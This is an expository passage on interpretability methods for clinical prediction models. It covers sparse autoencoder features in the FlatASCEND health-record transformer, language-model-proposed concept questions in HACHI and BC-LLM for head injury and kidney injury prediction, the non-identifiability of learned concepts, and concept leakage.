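Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) give enough detail in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* to show how much each choice matters. They studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that reads a coded record and predicts the next event and the time until it happens. The model represents each event as a single token (a unit from a fixed vocabulary), such as "metformin" or "troponin T, top fifth". It takes laboratory values as fifths of their range, so the invented ICU patient's creatinine of 2.4 would become "creatinine" plus the fifth it falls in.

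The model represents each event by 384 numbers. Sainsbury and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder at each of ten points in the network, from the input (layer 0) to the final output (layer 9). They did this for both MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, which holds the outpatient records of 19,000 patients. Each autoencoder converted the 384 numbers into 3,072 features, with *K* = 16.

To compare settings they used explained variance, the share of the variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction recovers. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. For layer 6 on INSPECT they tried three dictionary sizes and three values of *K*:

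| Features in the dictionary | *K* = 8 | *K* = 16 | *K* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.669 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| 3,072 | 0.671 | 0.848 | 0.939 |
| 6,144 | 0.672 | 0.851 | 0.941 |

Quadrupling the dictionary hardly improved the reconstruction, while doubling *K* from 8 to 16 raised explained variance by about 0.18. Sainsbury and colleagues chose 16 because further increases brought smaller gains. A small *K* makes the explanation easier to read, since 32 active features is a lot for a single laboratory result, but at *K* = 8 the explanation leaves out a third of the variation.

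Explained variance is of little help in choosing a dictionary size, because a bigger dictionary can reconstruct equally well and still be harder to interpret. With more features, the autoencoder may divide one broad concept into several narrow ones. *Glyph* (2026) calls this feature splitting and counters it with nested dictionaries, in which a small group of features has to reconstruct the embedding alone before larger groups add detail. In one dictionary for chest X-rays, *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* measured the equivalent of about 77 features for each clinical concept.

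The features a sparse autoencoder can find depend on the layer it is trained on. Near the input, an embedding mostly identifies its own token. Deeper embeddings contain more information from the surrounding record, which makes them more interesting and harder to reconstruct. On INSPECT, explained variance fell from 1.000 at layer 0 to 0.848 at layer 6, then recovered slightly to 0.860 at layer 9. Sainsbury and colleagues describe the same U-shaped curve for MIMIC-IV, but their figures keep falling, from 0.895 at layer 6 to 0.884 at layer 9, so layer 6 is the hardest to reconstruct only on INSPECT. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a similar decline in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, from a peak of about 85% at layers 3 and 4 to 77% at layer 17.

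Some features stop firing. A feature that never reaches the top *K* adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it stays dead. Sainsbury and colleagues checked every 500 training steps for features that had been silent for 1,000 steps, and restarted them from the inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing worst. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* instead uses an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In Geneformer, the number of dead features rose from 0 of 4,608 at layer 0 to 70 at layer 16, which is too few to matter much.

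### What the features in FlatASCEND respond to

To see what a feature represents, researchers look at the inputs on which it is most active. For INSPECT, Sainsbury and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each feature:

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of tokens per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as laboratory tests or drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |

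They read this as a progression from detecting tokens to representing clinical concepts. The layer 0 result largely follows from the set-up, because a dictionary of 3,072 features has more than enough to give each of the 220 tokens in the INSPECT vocabulary its own feature. The change by layer 6 is more informative, but a feature that responds to 30 tokens could represent a syndrome or an arbitrary mixture. The syndrome reading is favoured by the fact that 92.2% of layer 6 features drew more than half of their activity from one category, but the categories are very broad. A feature that responded to sodium, troponin and cholesterol would count as coherent because all three are laboratory tests.

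The individual examples are easier to judge. On MIMIC-IV, feature 2187 at layer 6 responded most to high troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. It also responded to a high white cell count and to electrolyte replacement, and it predicted death more strongly than any other single feature. Feature 696 responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination that intensive care staff use to sedate patients on ventilators. These drugs belong to different classes, so the feature represents a treatment situation that isn't recorded in any single entry. Clinicians would probably recognise the situation at once, but the feature, like the vasopressor rule for shock, detects what the staff decided to do.

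Other features remained simple. One responded only to a normal sodium result, even at layer 6, and warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, accounted for 84% of another's activations. The name "elevated troponin with leukocytosis" (a high white cell count) fits its feature only loosely, since high troponin accounted for just 30% of the activations. Sainsbury and colleagues picked their examples from features that concentrated on one category, so they are probably clearer than the average feature.

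### Most features do not return

Sainsbury and colleagues then trained the autoencoder from three different random starts and compared the dictionaries. For each pair of dictionaries, a matching algorithm paired the features one to one to maximize their total similarity. The researchers counted a feature as reproduced if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its match in every comparison, an angle of less than about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 384 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so a match this close is very unlikely to be chance.

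At layer 6, 21% of features met the criterion, compared with 42.3% at layer 0, 24.1% at layer 3 and 19.8% at layer 9. Sainsbury and colleagues cite 30% for large language models and suggest that FlatASCEND's small size and vocabulary explain the difference. Surprisingly, fewer than half of the features met it even at layer 0, where they mostly detect fixed tokens. This may be because 3,072 features are far more than 220 tokens need, and each training run uses the surplus differently.

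These percentages come from INSPECT, while the troponin and sedation features come from MIMIC-IV, so it isn't known whether either feature would reappear after retraining. The test was also mild, because it varied only the autoencoder. Directions from two separately trained record models would not share coordinates, so they could not be compared in this way. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features as illustrations, not as robust biomarkers. A hospital clinician might spend a day naming features and find most of the names obsolete after the next training run.

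### Full stays compared with the first 48 hours

Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether the features retain the information needed to predict death. They averaged each patient's features over all events and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They did the same with the original 384 numbers (the dense embedding) and with counts of each token.

| Dataset | Part of the record used | Sparse features | Dense embedding | Token count |
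|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU | Full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT | Full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The numbers are AUCs. On full records, the sparse features score higher in every comparison. Sainsbury and colleagues warn that an AUC of 0.997 here does not indicate an almost perfect predictor, because the record of a full stay includes orders for comfort care, the withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory results of a dying patient. This is outcome leakage, meaning that the input contains information that exists only because the outcome has already happened or staff have already recognised it. A model that detects a comfort-care order is detecting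 a conclusion the doctors have already reached, when a prediction is no longer useful.

FlatASCEND's vocabulary includes a token for death. Sainsbury and colleagues say they excluded it from the token counts, but do not mention excluding it for the other two methods. If it remained in the sequences, a single feature responding to it could account for much of the 0.997. TopK would favour such a feature because it preserves a strong, rare signal that averaging a dense embedding would dilute.

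With only the first 48 hours of an ICU stay, the sparse features lose their advantage. On eICU the loss is small, 0.871 against 0.880, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. This is respectable because FlatASCEND had never trained on eICU, although the autoencoder had learned its dictionary from the model's eICU embeddings. On MIMIC-IV, replacing the embedding with the sparse features lowers accuracy, and they do worse than token counts, which need no neural network. The INSPECT result is in the same direction but is based on only 41 deaths.

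The loss arises partly because the reconstruction omits some variation that evidently helps predict death. Overfitting may also contribute, since the regression has eight times as many inputs with the sparse features. Neither explains why the loss is almost nine times larger on MIMIC-IV than on eICU.

Leakage also weakens another of the study's conclusions. On full records, sparse features predicted death better, while dense embeddings predicted length of stay better. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that TopK preserves discrete events and discards gradual differences in magnitude. To rule out an effect of the small *K*, they repeated the test on INSPECT with larger values. As *K* rose from 16 to 128, the AUC for death rose from 0.929 to 0.960, while *R*² for length of stay (the share of its variation that the regression explains) fell from 0.133 to −0.152, compared with 0.673 for the dense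 embedding. A negative *R*² means that the regression did worse than guessing the average stay for everyone. Since a larger *K* keeps more information, overfitting seems at least as likely an explanation as specialisation in discrete events. Both trends also come from full records, and the sparse features lost their advantage for death in the time-limited tests.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

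Language model researchers have had the same disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse features did not beat classifiers that used the model's own embeddings. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, several simple methods detected concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

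Peng and colleagues argue that these tests evaluate sparse autoencoders on the wrong tasks, because in each one the researcher already knows which concept to detect or act on. A classifier can then learn directly from the full embedding, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from a reconstruction that contains less information. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which concept matters can't train a classifier for it, but can look through the candidates in the autoencoder's dictionary.

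A team that wants to know whether a health record model represents acute kidney injury should use a concept vector, as Mincu and colleagues did. If it has no idea what the model has learned, it should look through a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The hospital should still use the dense embedding for predictions. Explaining those predictions with the dictionary raises a problem of faithfulness, because the explanation omits whatever the reconstruction lost. On MIMIC-IV, that loss may be large enough to affect the predictions.

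### Removing features to see what changes

Sainsbury and colleagues used a well-known drug effect to test whether features influence the model's output. Warfarin raises the INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, and when FlatASCEND generated possible continuations of patients' records, warfarin was followed by higher INR values. The researchers set the features for high INR to zero and generated the continuations again for 200 patients. If the model relied on those features, warfarin's effect on INR should have weakened.

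The obvious way to do this is to replace the embedding with a reconstruction that lacks the chosen features. But the reconstruction also introduces an error of around 10% at every event, which can hide the effect of removing a few features. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore added only the difference to the original embedding:

*h*′ = *h* + *W*ₔ(*z*′ − *z*),

where *z*′ is *z* with the chosen features set to zero. If nothing is removed, *h*′ equals *h* exactly. This reduced the background noise by a factor of about 86, and other studies could use the technique whatever one thinks of the warfarin result.

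They ran four versions of the experiment and compared each with removing random features. A negative number means warfarin had a weaker effect.

| Version | High-INR features | Random features, average |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, embedding replaced | +0.034 | +0.011 |
| Layer 6, difference only | −0.010 | +0.037 |
| Layer 9, difference only | −0.039 | −0.022 |
| Layer 9, stronger intervention | −0.140 | −0.055 |

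In three of the four versions, the high-INR features had a larger effect than the average random set. One of these was the first version, where the effect of warfarin became stronger instead of weaker. None of the four results lay clearly outside the range that random sets produced, and there were only 10 to 20 random sets for each version. The largest change, −0.140, would more than reverse the original warfarin effect of +0.052, which looks more like general damage to the model than the removal of one relationship. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive but not significant, and leave open whether FlatASCEND uses these features for the relationship between warfarin and INR.

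### A learned classification unlike the ICD codes

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes larger claims for the method. It also applies sparse autoencoders to a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV, and it uses a language model to describe the features. The study reports that the transformer has learned a clinical ontology (a way of dividing up and relating diseases) that differs from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the system behind most diagnosis codes. The features are organised by how common they are, and some single features may match known syndromes.

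A model's groupings could plausibly differ from those of the ICD, which is used for statistics and billing and groups diseases largely by organ system and cause. A model trained on sequences of events is more likely to group events that occur together. For example, FlatASCEND's sedation feature combines three classes of drug that appear in the same patients' records, and it corresponds to no diagnosis.

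The ICML study supports its interpretation in two ways. First, it compares the features with phenotypes based on ICD codes that were held out for testing, and finds that they align. This is consistent with the claim that the features form a different ontology, because a feature can be active in patients who have a sepsis code while the features closest to it concern vasopressors and lactate instead of other infections. The agreement shows that features pick out real groups of patients, but it can't show that the relationships between features are medically useful.

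The other is activation patching. Researchers usually run a model on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and measure what changes after that point. The study used patching to trace how syndrome features in later layers build on simpler features in earlier ones, and it found measurable effects between the pairs of features tested. This is better evidence of a mechanism than two features being active in the same patients. But an effect on another feature is easier to demonstrate than an effect on the model's output, which Sainsbury and colleagues looked for with warfarin and could not establish.

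The claim about an ontology also depends more on stability than a claim about any single feature does. If four in five features change with the random start, as they did in FlatASCEND, a classification derived from one dictionary might partly reflect that training run. The broad groups could still stay the same, for example if one run had a single feature for sedation and another had three. Researchers could test this by training several autoencoders on the same model and comparing how they group the same patients.

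## Having a language model propose concepts from clinical notes

A language model can propose concepts by writing yes-or-no questions about patients' notes, such as "Does the note mention infiltrates in both lungs?" For the invented ICU patient, the answer is yes. The language model answers each question for every patient, and a small regression predicts the outcome from the answers. These concepts are in words from the start, while a sparse autoencoder's features have no names until somebody studies the inputs that activate them. The search for concepts uses outcome labels, but no expert has to label examples of the concepts.

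Choosing the questions is the hard part. Smoking alone could be covered by "Does she smoke now?", "Did she ever smoke?" or "Is she trying to quit?", and each divides the patients differently. Nobody can list every possible question in advance, so the method has to search for good ones.

### The search

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, describe HACHI, in which a language model runs the search and a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the result after each round. A round goes like this:

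1. The language model reads every patient's notes and lists short key phrases, with synonyms and broader terms.
2. A logistic regression on these phrases finds the ones most associated with the outcome.
3. The language model turns the top phrases into *k* questions and answers them for every patient.
4. A second regression predicts the outcome from the answers.
5. The program takes out one question and ranks the phrases again, this time by what they add to the remaining questions. The language model proposes at least six replacements and answers those too. The program keeps the replacement that gives the highest AUC on a separate set of patients, provided it beats the old question, and moves on to the next position.

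In the regression of step 4, each answer counts as 1 for yes or 0 for no, and a penalty keeps the weights small. The re-ranking in step 5 stops the search from finding the same concept twice. Once the questions include "loss of consciousness", the phrase "fainted" adds little information, so it drops down the list, and "unsteady walk" may rise.

HACHI builds on BC-LLM, a Bayesian search that Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. BC-LLM splits the patients at random into two halves, A and B. The language model sees a summary of half A and proposes a question *c*′ to replace *c*. In the simplest version, the program accepts the proposal with probability

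min{1, *p*(*y*ᴮ | *y*ᴬ, *c*′) / *p*(*y*ᴮ | *y*ᴬ, *c*)},

where *y*ᴬ and *y*ᴮ are the outcomes in the two halves and the other questions stay fixed. The ratio compares how well the two questions predict the half that the language model didn't see, so a bad proposal usually fails. A slightly worse question still gets in some of the time, which lets the search leave a dead end. How often a question recurs over the run then indicates how sure one can be of it. HACHI gives up this measure and simply takes the best candidate. To see which questions are stable, the team runs the search from several random starts and compares the results.

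Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on MIMIC-IV notes with an artificial outcome computed from five questions about alcohol, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 patients, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that was given those five questions. They also tested it on a real outcome, whether heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Adding four BC-LLM questions to an existing model raised its AUC only from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated those questions 2.5 out of 3 for relevance and rated the other methods' concepts at most 2.1.

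### Head injuries in children

A CT scan shows whether a child who has hit her head has a brain injury, but the radiation can cause cancer, so emergency doctors want to scan only children at risk of brain injury. Feng and colleagues used HACHI to look for five questions that predict a diagnosis of traumatic brain injury. They took 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without it from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of a children's hospital. To keep the diagnosis out of the input, they used only the history and physical examination from doctors' notes, and included other notes only if staff had written them before any scan.

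| Round | Change | Questions and their weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard prompts | Loss of consciousness 2.70, brain bleed 1.74, neurological event 1.58, note mentions Glasgow Coma Scale 1.23, seizure-free 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | New wording, children with earlier scans removed | Loss of consciousness 3.46, normal Glasgow score and aged 2 or over 1.50, convulsions 1.04, altered mental status 0.82, intact cranial nerves −0.65 | 0.90 |
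| 3 | Signs of weights must fit expectation | Loss of consciousness 4.34, history of mild brain injury 1.41, swelling at the back of the head 1.21, vision changes 1.07, memory intact −0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Both campuses count equally | Unconsciousness 1.58, altered mental status 0.73, a headache 0.25, any head trauma 0.08, a normal gait −0.22 | 0.91 |

The AUC of 0.92 in the first round surprised the team, and two of the questions partly explained it. One was whether the note mentioned a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is. The score's value didn't matter, so the question captured a habit of note-writing. The "brain bleed" question was worse, because doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan, and many of the children had come from other emergency departments that had already scanned and diagnosed them. This is outcome leakage, as in the FlatASCEND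 results on full hospital stays. The team's date filter missed it, but a doctor could spot it by reading the five short questions.

For Round 2, the team removed the children with earlier results, which left 304 of the 400 cases. It also required every question to begin "Does the note mention the patient having", so that questions would be about patients instead of notes. The new wording may not have worked, because a normal Glasgow score now raised the predicted risk when it should have lowered it. Feng and colleagues treated this as a weight with the wrong sign, but it could equally reflect the old writing habit, since a clinician can't record a normal score without mentioning the scale.

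In Round 3, the program accepted a question only if its weight had the expected sign. The clinical team had raised the objection behind this rule, but the language model supplied the expected signs. The rule makes the final model look more sensible to a doctor. However, a wrong sign is often the first evidence of a fault in the data, and the rule discards the question without anyone finding the fault. It also excludes relationships that are real but unexpected.

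The team then checked the two campuses separately and found AUCs of 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland had supplied about three quarters of the patients. It is a trauma centre that receives more serious cases, and loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children much better there. In round 4, the team gave each campus the same total weight in training, so a Mission Bay child counted about three times as much as an Oakland child. Mission Bay's AUC rose to 0.80 and Oakland's stayed at 0.93, although the weight on loss of consciousness fell by more than half.

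In the final model, unconsciousness multiplies the odds of a brain injury by e^1.58, or about 4.9, and headache by 1.3. "Head trauma" is nearly useless, with a weight of 0.08 and a "yes" for 95% of the children, even though the prompt forbids questions with the same answer for almost everyone. "Normal gait" probably measures in part which examinations the staff were able to do, because nobody asks an unconscious child to walk, and the answer is "no" both for a child who staggers and for one whose notes don't mention walking.

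### How much better than the existing rule?

Doctors usually decide whether to order a scan using the PECARN rule, which relies on a handful of signs such as altered mental status and a severe mechanism of injury. PECARN had an AUC of 0.75 when the language model extracted those signs from the same notes. Feng and colleagues also combined the features that PECARN's developers had first considered with suggestions from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. Without any later refinement, this list had an AUC of 0.88.

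The gap between 0.75 and 0.91 overstates HACHI's advantage over PECARN. PECARN's developers built it to find children at very low risk of a *clinically important* brain injury while missing almost no such injuries, whereas HACHI learned to predict this hospital's diagnosis codes. The fairer comparison is with the brainstormed list, which four rounds of work improved on by 0.03.

Doctors using such a rule want it to spare as many uninjured children as possible a scan (its specificity) while still catching a fixed share of the injured ones (its sensitivity). With sensitivity set as close as possible to 90%, specificity was 56% for PECARN, 64% for the brainstormed list and 81% for the final HACHI model, although PECARN caught slightly more of the injured children (94% against 91%). The first HACHI model had the highest AUC but a specificity of only 48%. These figures are rough, and the interval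 for the final model's specificity runs from 55% to 88%.

The web page where the team reviews each round also shows the results on the held-out test patients and the individual errors. By Round 4, the team could have reacted to the test results three times, which tends to make the last AUC too optimistic. Testing on patients from a later period guards against this.

### Kidney injury after surgery

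Feng and colleagues ran such a test in their second case, predicting acute kidney injury (AKI) within seven days of general surgery. The notes were anaesthetists' preoperative assessments of 800 patients who developed AKI and 800 who didn't. An existing score by Kheterpal and colleagues uses 11 features, so the team looked for ten questions.

| Model | AUC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
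|---|---|---|
| HACHI, Round 1: features of the patient only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, Round 2: type of surgery added | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, Round 3: definitions with examples | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal score | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| Brainstormed list of 30 questions | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The standard prompts had told the language model to look for features of the patient. The large gain came from the clinical team pointing out that the type of operation often matters more. Round 2 then identified exploratory abdominal surgery as raising the risk and minimally invasive surgery as lowering it. The gain held up in the later period, where HACHI beat both alternatives by about 0.1, which is the best evidence for the method in either case study.

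In Round 3 the team asked for more precise questions, because two clinicians might answer a vague one differently for the same patient. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.73 to this change. But in the later period AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76, so the added precision didn't help prediction there. It may still help doctors agree on the answers, which AUC doesn't measure.

Some of the new definitions also changed the concept. The question on chronic kidney disease gives "a history of CKD or elevated creatinine levels" as examples, so the invented ICU patient, whose creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.4 in a day, would get a "yes" for a chronic disease she may not have. Under the obesity question, "overweight status" also counts as a "yes". Even a concept first defined in words can mean something other than its short name suggests, as the psychiatrist's "overweight" concept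 did once it included diabetes drugs.

### When the language model fills in the answers

HACHI's weights depend on the language model's answers, but a doctor using the finished model at the bedside will answer the questions herself. Feng and colleagues rely on earlier studies of GPT models for evidence that the language model's answers are accurate. They acknowledge that accuracy varies between language models and that this may make predictions worse.

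Narain and colleagues also used answers from a language model in their model for diagnosing lung failure. They split long notes into pieces, asked the same question about each piece, and recorded "yes" for the patient if any answer was "yes". If the language model wrongly answers "yes" for 2% of pieces, and the errors are independent, a record of ten pieces has an 18% chance of a false "yes". For one patient, a false "yes" about cardiac arrest turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Changing that answer to "no" restored the correct diagnosis, but someone has to notice such an error before making this easy fix.

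Random errors mostly weaken a concept. On photographs of birds, *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that replacing expert labels with a language model's lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 68.5%. Errors that depend on the outcome are more dangerous because they can make an unrelated concept look predictive. Suppose 40% of children have a headache whether or not their brain is injured, but the notes on injured children are more detailed, so the language model finds 95% of their headaches and only 70% of the other children's. It would then report headaches in 38% of injured children and 28% of the rest. The odds ratio is (38/62) / (28/72), or about 1.58, which gives headache a weight of 0.45 when its true weight is zero. HACHI's actual weight for headache was 0.25.

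This example is invented, but the problem has occurred in real data. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports a regression in which using variables filled in by a language model reversed the sign of a coefficient. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a language model to annotate data means choosing a pattern of errors, and illustrates this with a search of patients' notes for side effects of an antibiotic.

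The remedy is to have experts answer the questions for a random sample of patients, then use the differences between their answers and the language model's to correct the weights. In the political science data, this removed the bias but widened the confidence intervals. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) derives a correction for survival models that needs only a summary of the extraction's accuracy. For HACHI, a clinician would have to check five or ten questions in perhaps a few hundred charts. This is some of the labelling the method was meant to avoid, but far less than a concept bottleneck model needs.

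Answers can also contain more information than a yes or no. Feng and colleagues describe binary answers, but their sample prompt for the head-injury study has the model return a probability between 0 and 1. If a note describes a violent car crash but doesn't mention consciousness, an answer of 0.3 to "loss of consciousness" gives the regression information about the crash, a problem called concept leakage. The BC-LLM paper warns against it and says the risk is greatest when the extraction and the prediction are trained together, which HACHI doesn't do.

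The language model's prior beliefs shape the questions as well. In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) had two language models each write 50 questions for predicting death in the ICU from MIMIC-III admission notes. Both ranked age in their top five, but only one ranked cognitive function there. A smaller language model then predicted death from the written answers, with a best AUC of 0.860 or 0.869 depending on which model had written the questions, against 0.889 and 0.882 from the full notes. Fifty open questions evidently keep most of the information in the notes that helps predict death. HACHI's five or ten yes-or-no questions keep much less, but a doctor can calculate its model's predictions by hand. The questions don't come from prior beliefs alone, though. When Feng and colleagues ran the first head-injury round without telling the language model which outcome it was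 predicting, it still recovered a few of PECARN's signs.

### Does the search need clinicians?

Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, tried to do without clinical experts. In their system, SNOW, one language-model agent proposes features from the notes, another extracts the values, and a third checks a sample of values against the notes and orders corrections. SNOW's features predicted prostate cancer recurrence with an AUC of 0.761, compared with 0.771 for features that oncologists had defined and extracted over a year. Only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, far too few to show that the two sets of features are equally good. Clinical expertise also contributed to SNOW, because the year of work with the oncologists had guided its design.

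An agent that checks values against notes would probably have passed "brain bleed", because the notes did mention one. To find the fault, someone had to know when doctors learn about a bleed and then look into where the children had come from. More searching wouldn't have replaced this work, since Feng and colleagues saw no significant improvement from running the loop longer within a round.

Their two teams each had one practising clinician and spent one to two hours on feedback per round. Both clinicians co-authored the paper. They chose what to change and then judged whether the resulting concepts made sense, so their approval doesn't show whether doctors who had no part in building the model would agree. Everyone who gave feedback also worked at the same institution, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether another team would have found similar concepts.

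## Why a predictive concept may have no clinical meaning

Training without concept labels rewards only accurate predictions, so another team could train the same kind of model on the same patients, reach the same AUC and find different concepts.

### Different concepts, identical predictions

Suppose a model calculates a risk score from two yes-or-no concepts, raised creatinine (*c*₁) and low blood pressure (*c*₂), with weights *w* = (2, 1):

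score = *w* · *c* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂.

Multiplying the concepts by the matrix *A* = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] replaces them with their sum, *c*₁ + *c*₂, and their difference, *c*₁ − *c*₂. If the weights change to *A*⁻ᵀ*w* (the transposed inverse of *A* times *w*), the score stays the same, because

(*A*⁻ᵀ*w*) · (*Ac*) = *w*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*Ac* = *w* · *c*.

Here the new weights are (1.5, 0.5).

| Patient | Sum | Difference | 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ | 1.5 × sum + 0.5 × difference |
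|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised creatinine only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low blood pressure only | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every patient gets the same score from either pair, so outcome data can't show which pair is right. Any invertible matrix would give another such pair, so there are infinitely many. The difference has no clinical name, since it is 0 for a patient with neither problem and for a patient with both. The sum is more likely to mislead, because a reader could call it "organ failure" and not investigate further.

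Requiring yes-or-no values rules out this sum and difference, which each take three values, but not every alternative. If the last step of the model gives each combination of concepts its own probability, the model can replace "low blood pressure" with "exactly one of the two problems". Together with "raised creatinine", this still separates all four kinds of patient. A little expert input can greatly narrow the choice. In the artificial data of Brown and colleagues, fixing one concept reduced the seven valid sets to two, and every selection method found both.

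In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that if two or more independent hidden factors *z* generate the data, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, although every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z*. For example, suppose the severity of kidney disease and the severity of heart disease are independent and follow the same bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new independent factors with that same bell curve, each depending equally on both diseases. Both pairs can generate the same records, so a method that uses only the records can't determine which pair is real. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), from the same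 group, even infinite data would not help.

The theorem applies to methods that make no assumptions about the data. To test existing methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated these factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. There was also no reliable way to pick the good runs without labels. Settings that did best on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and measure. The percentages may not carry over to health records, but a hospital team without concept labels would also struggle to tell which run to keep.

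Concepts become recoverable under stronger assumptions. In the classical case, the factors are independent, don't follow bell curves and combine linearly, but kidney failure and shock are clearly not independent. Locatello and colleagues see more promise in the order of events over time, which health records contain, and in weak labels, such as knowing that two examples share a factor. For sparse autoencoders, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives four conditions: low reconstruction error, dense enough data, distinct directions for concepts that occur together, and enough variety in which concepts occur together. The last is hard to meet in intensive care. If nearly every patient with low blood pressure receives norepinephrine, it is hard to distinguish the low blood pressure from its treatment in the data. It is also hard to check whether a model has recovered the true features.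 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that researchers can measure this only in synthetic data, where they know the true features.

To detect the problem, a team can retrain the model from several random starts and compare the concept values for the same patients. If the AUC hardly changes but the concept values disagree, prediction alone did not determine the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run uses the same method and data and may contain the same mistake.

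### A second fact in a concept's value

A concept with the right name can still carry other information in its numerical value. Suppose 200 patients all have a fast heart rate, and the model gives "fast heart rate" a value of 0.97 for the 100 on norepinephrine and 0.90 for the 100 who aren't. In the first group 40% die, and in the second 10%. A predictor that receives only "yes" has to give everyone a risk of 25%. If it receives the exact values, it can give each group its correct risk, so it uses information about the drug even though the drug doesn't appear in the explanation. A doctor who confirms the fast heart rate by changing 0.90 to 1 might quadruple the patient's predicted risk.

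This is concept leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines it as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *c* is the concept's true value, *ĉ* the value the model gives it and *H* the remaining uncertainty about the outcome *y*. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits if one knows only that the heart rate is fast, and 0.72 bits if one also sees the decimals. The leakage is therefore 0.09 bits.

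*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits the finding to two 2021 papers, by Margeloiu and colleagues and by Mahinpei and colleagues. Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make predictions worse, and a leaky concept can still be accurate. In the example, "fast heart rate" is right for all 200 patients. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image model that stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helped it predict "male". One test for leakage is to keep only concepts that should have nothing to do with the outcome and see how well they predict it. A second is to train one classifier on the true concept values and one on the model's values, and measure how much better the one trained on the model's values does.

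*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on concepts that a method discovered in images. It measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the outcome and about each other than the true concepts do.

| Design | Extra information about the outcome | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
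| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model represents each concept by several numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for extra information. The energy-based design looks best only because it predicts the outcome directly from the image and not from its concepts, so its low leakage score is not good evidence for the design. The figures also come from a single random start.

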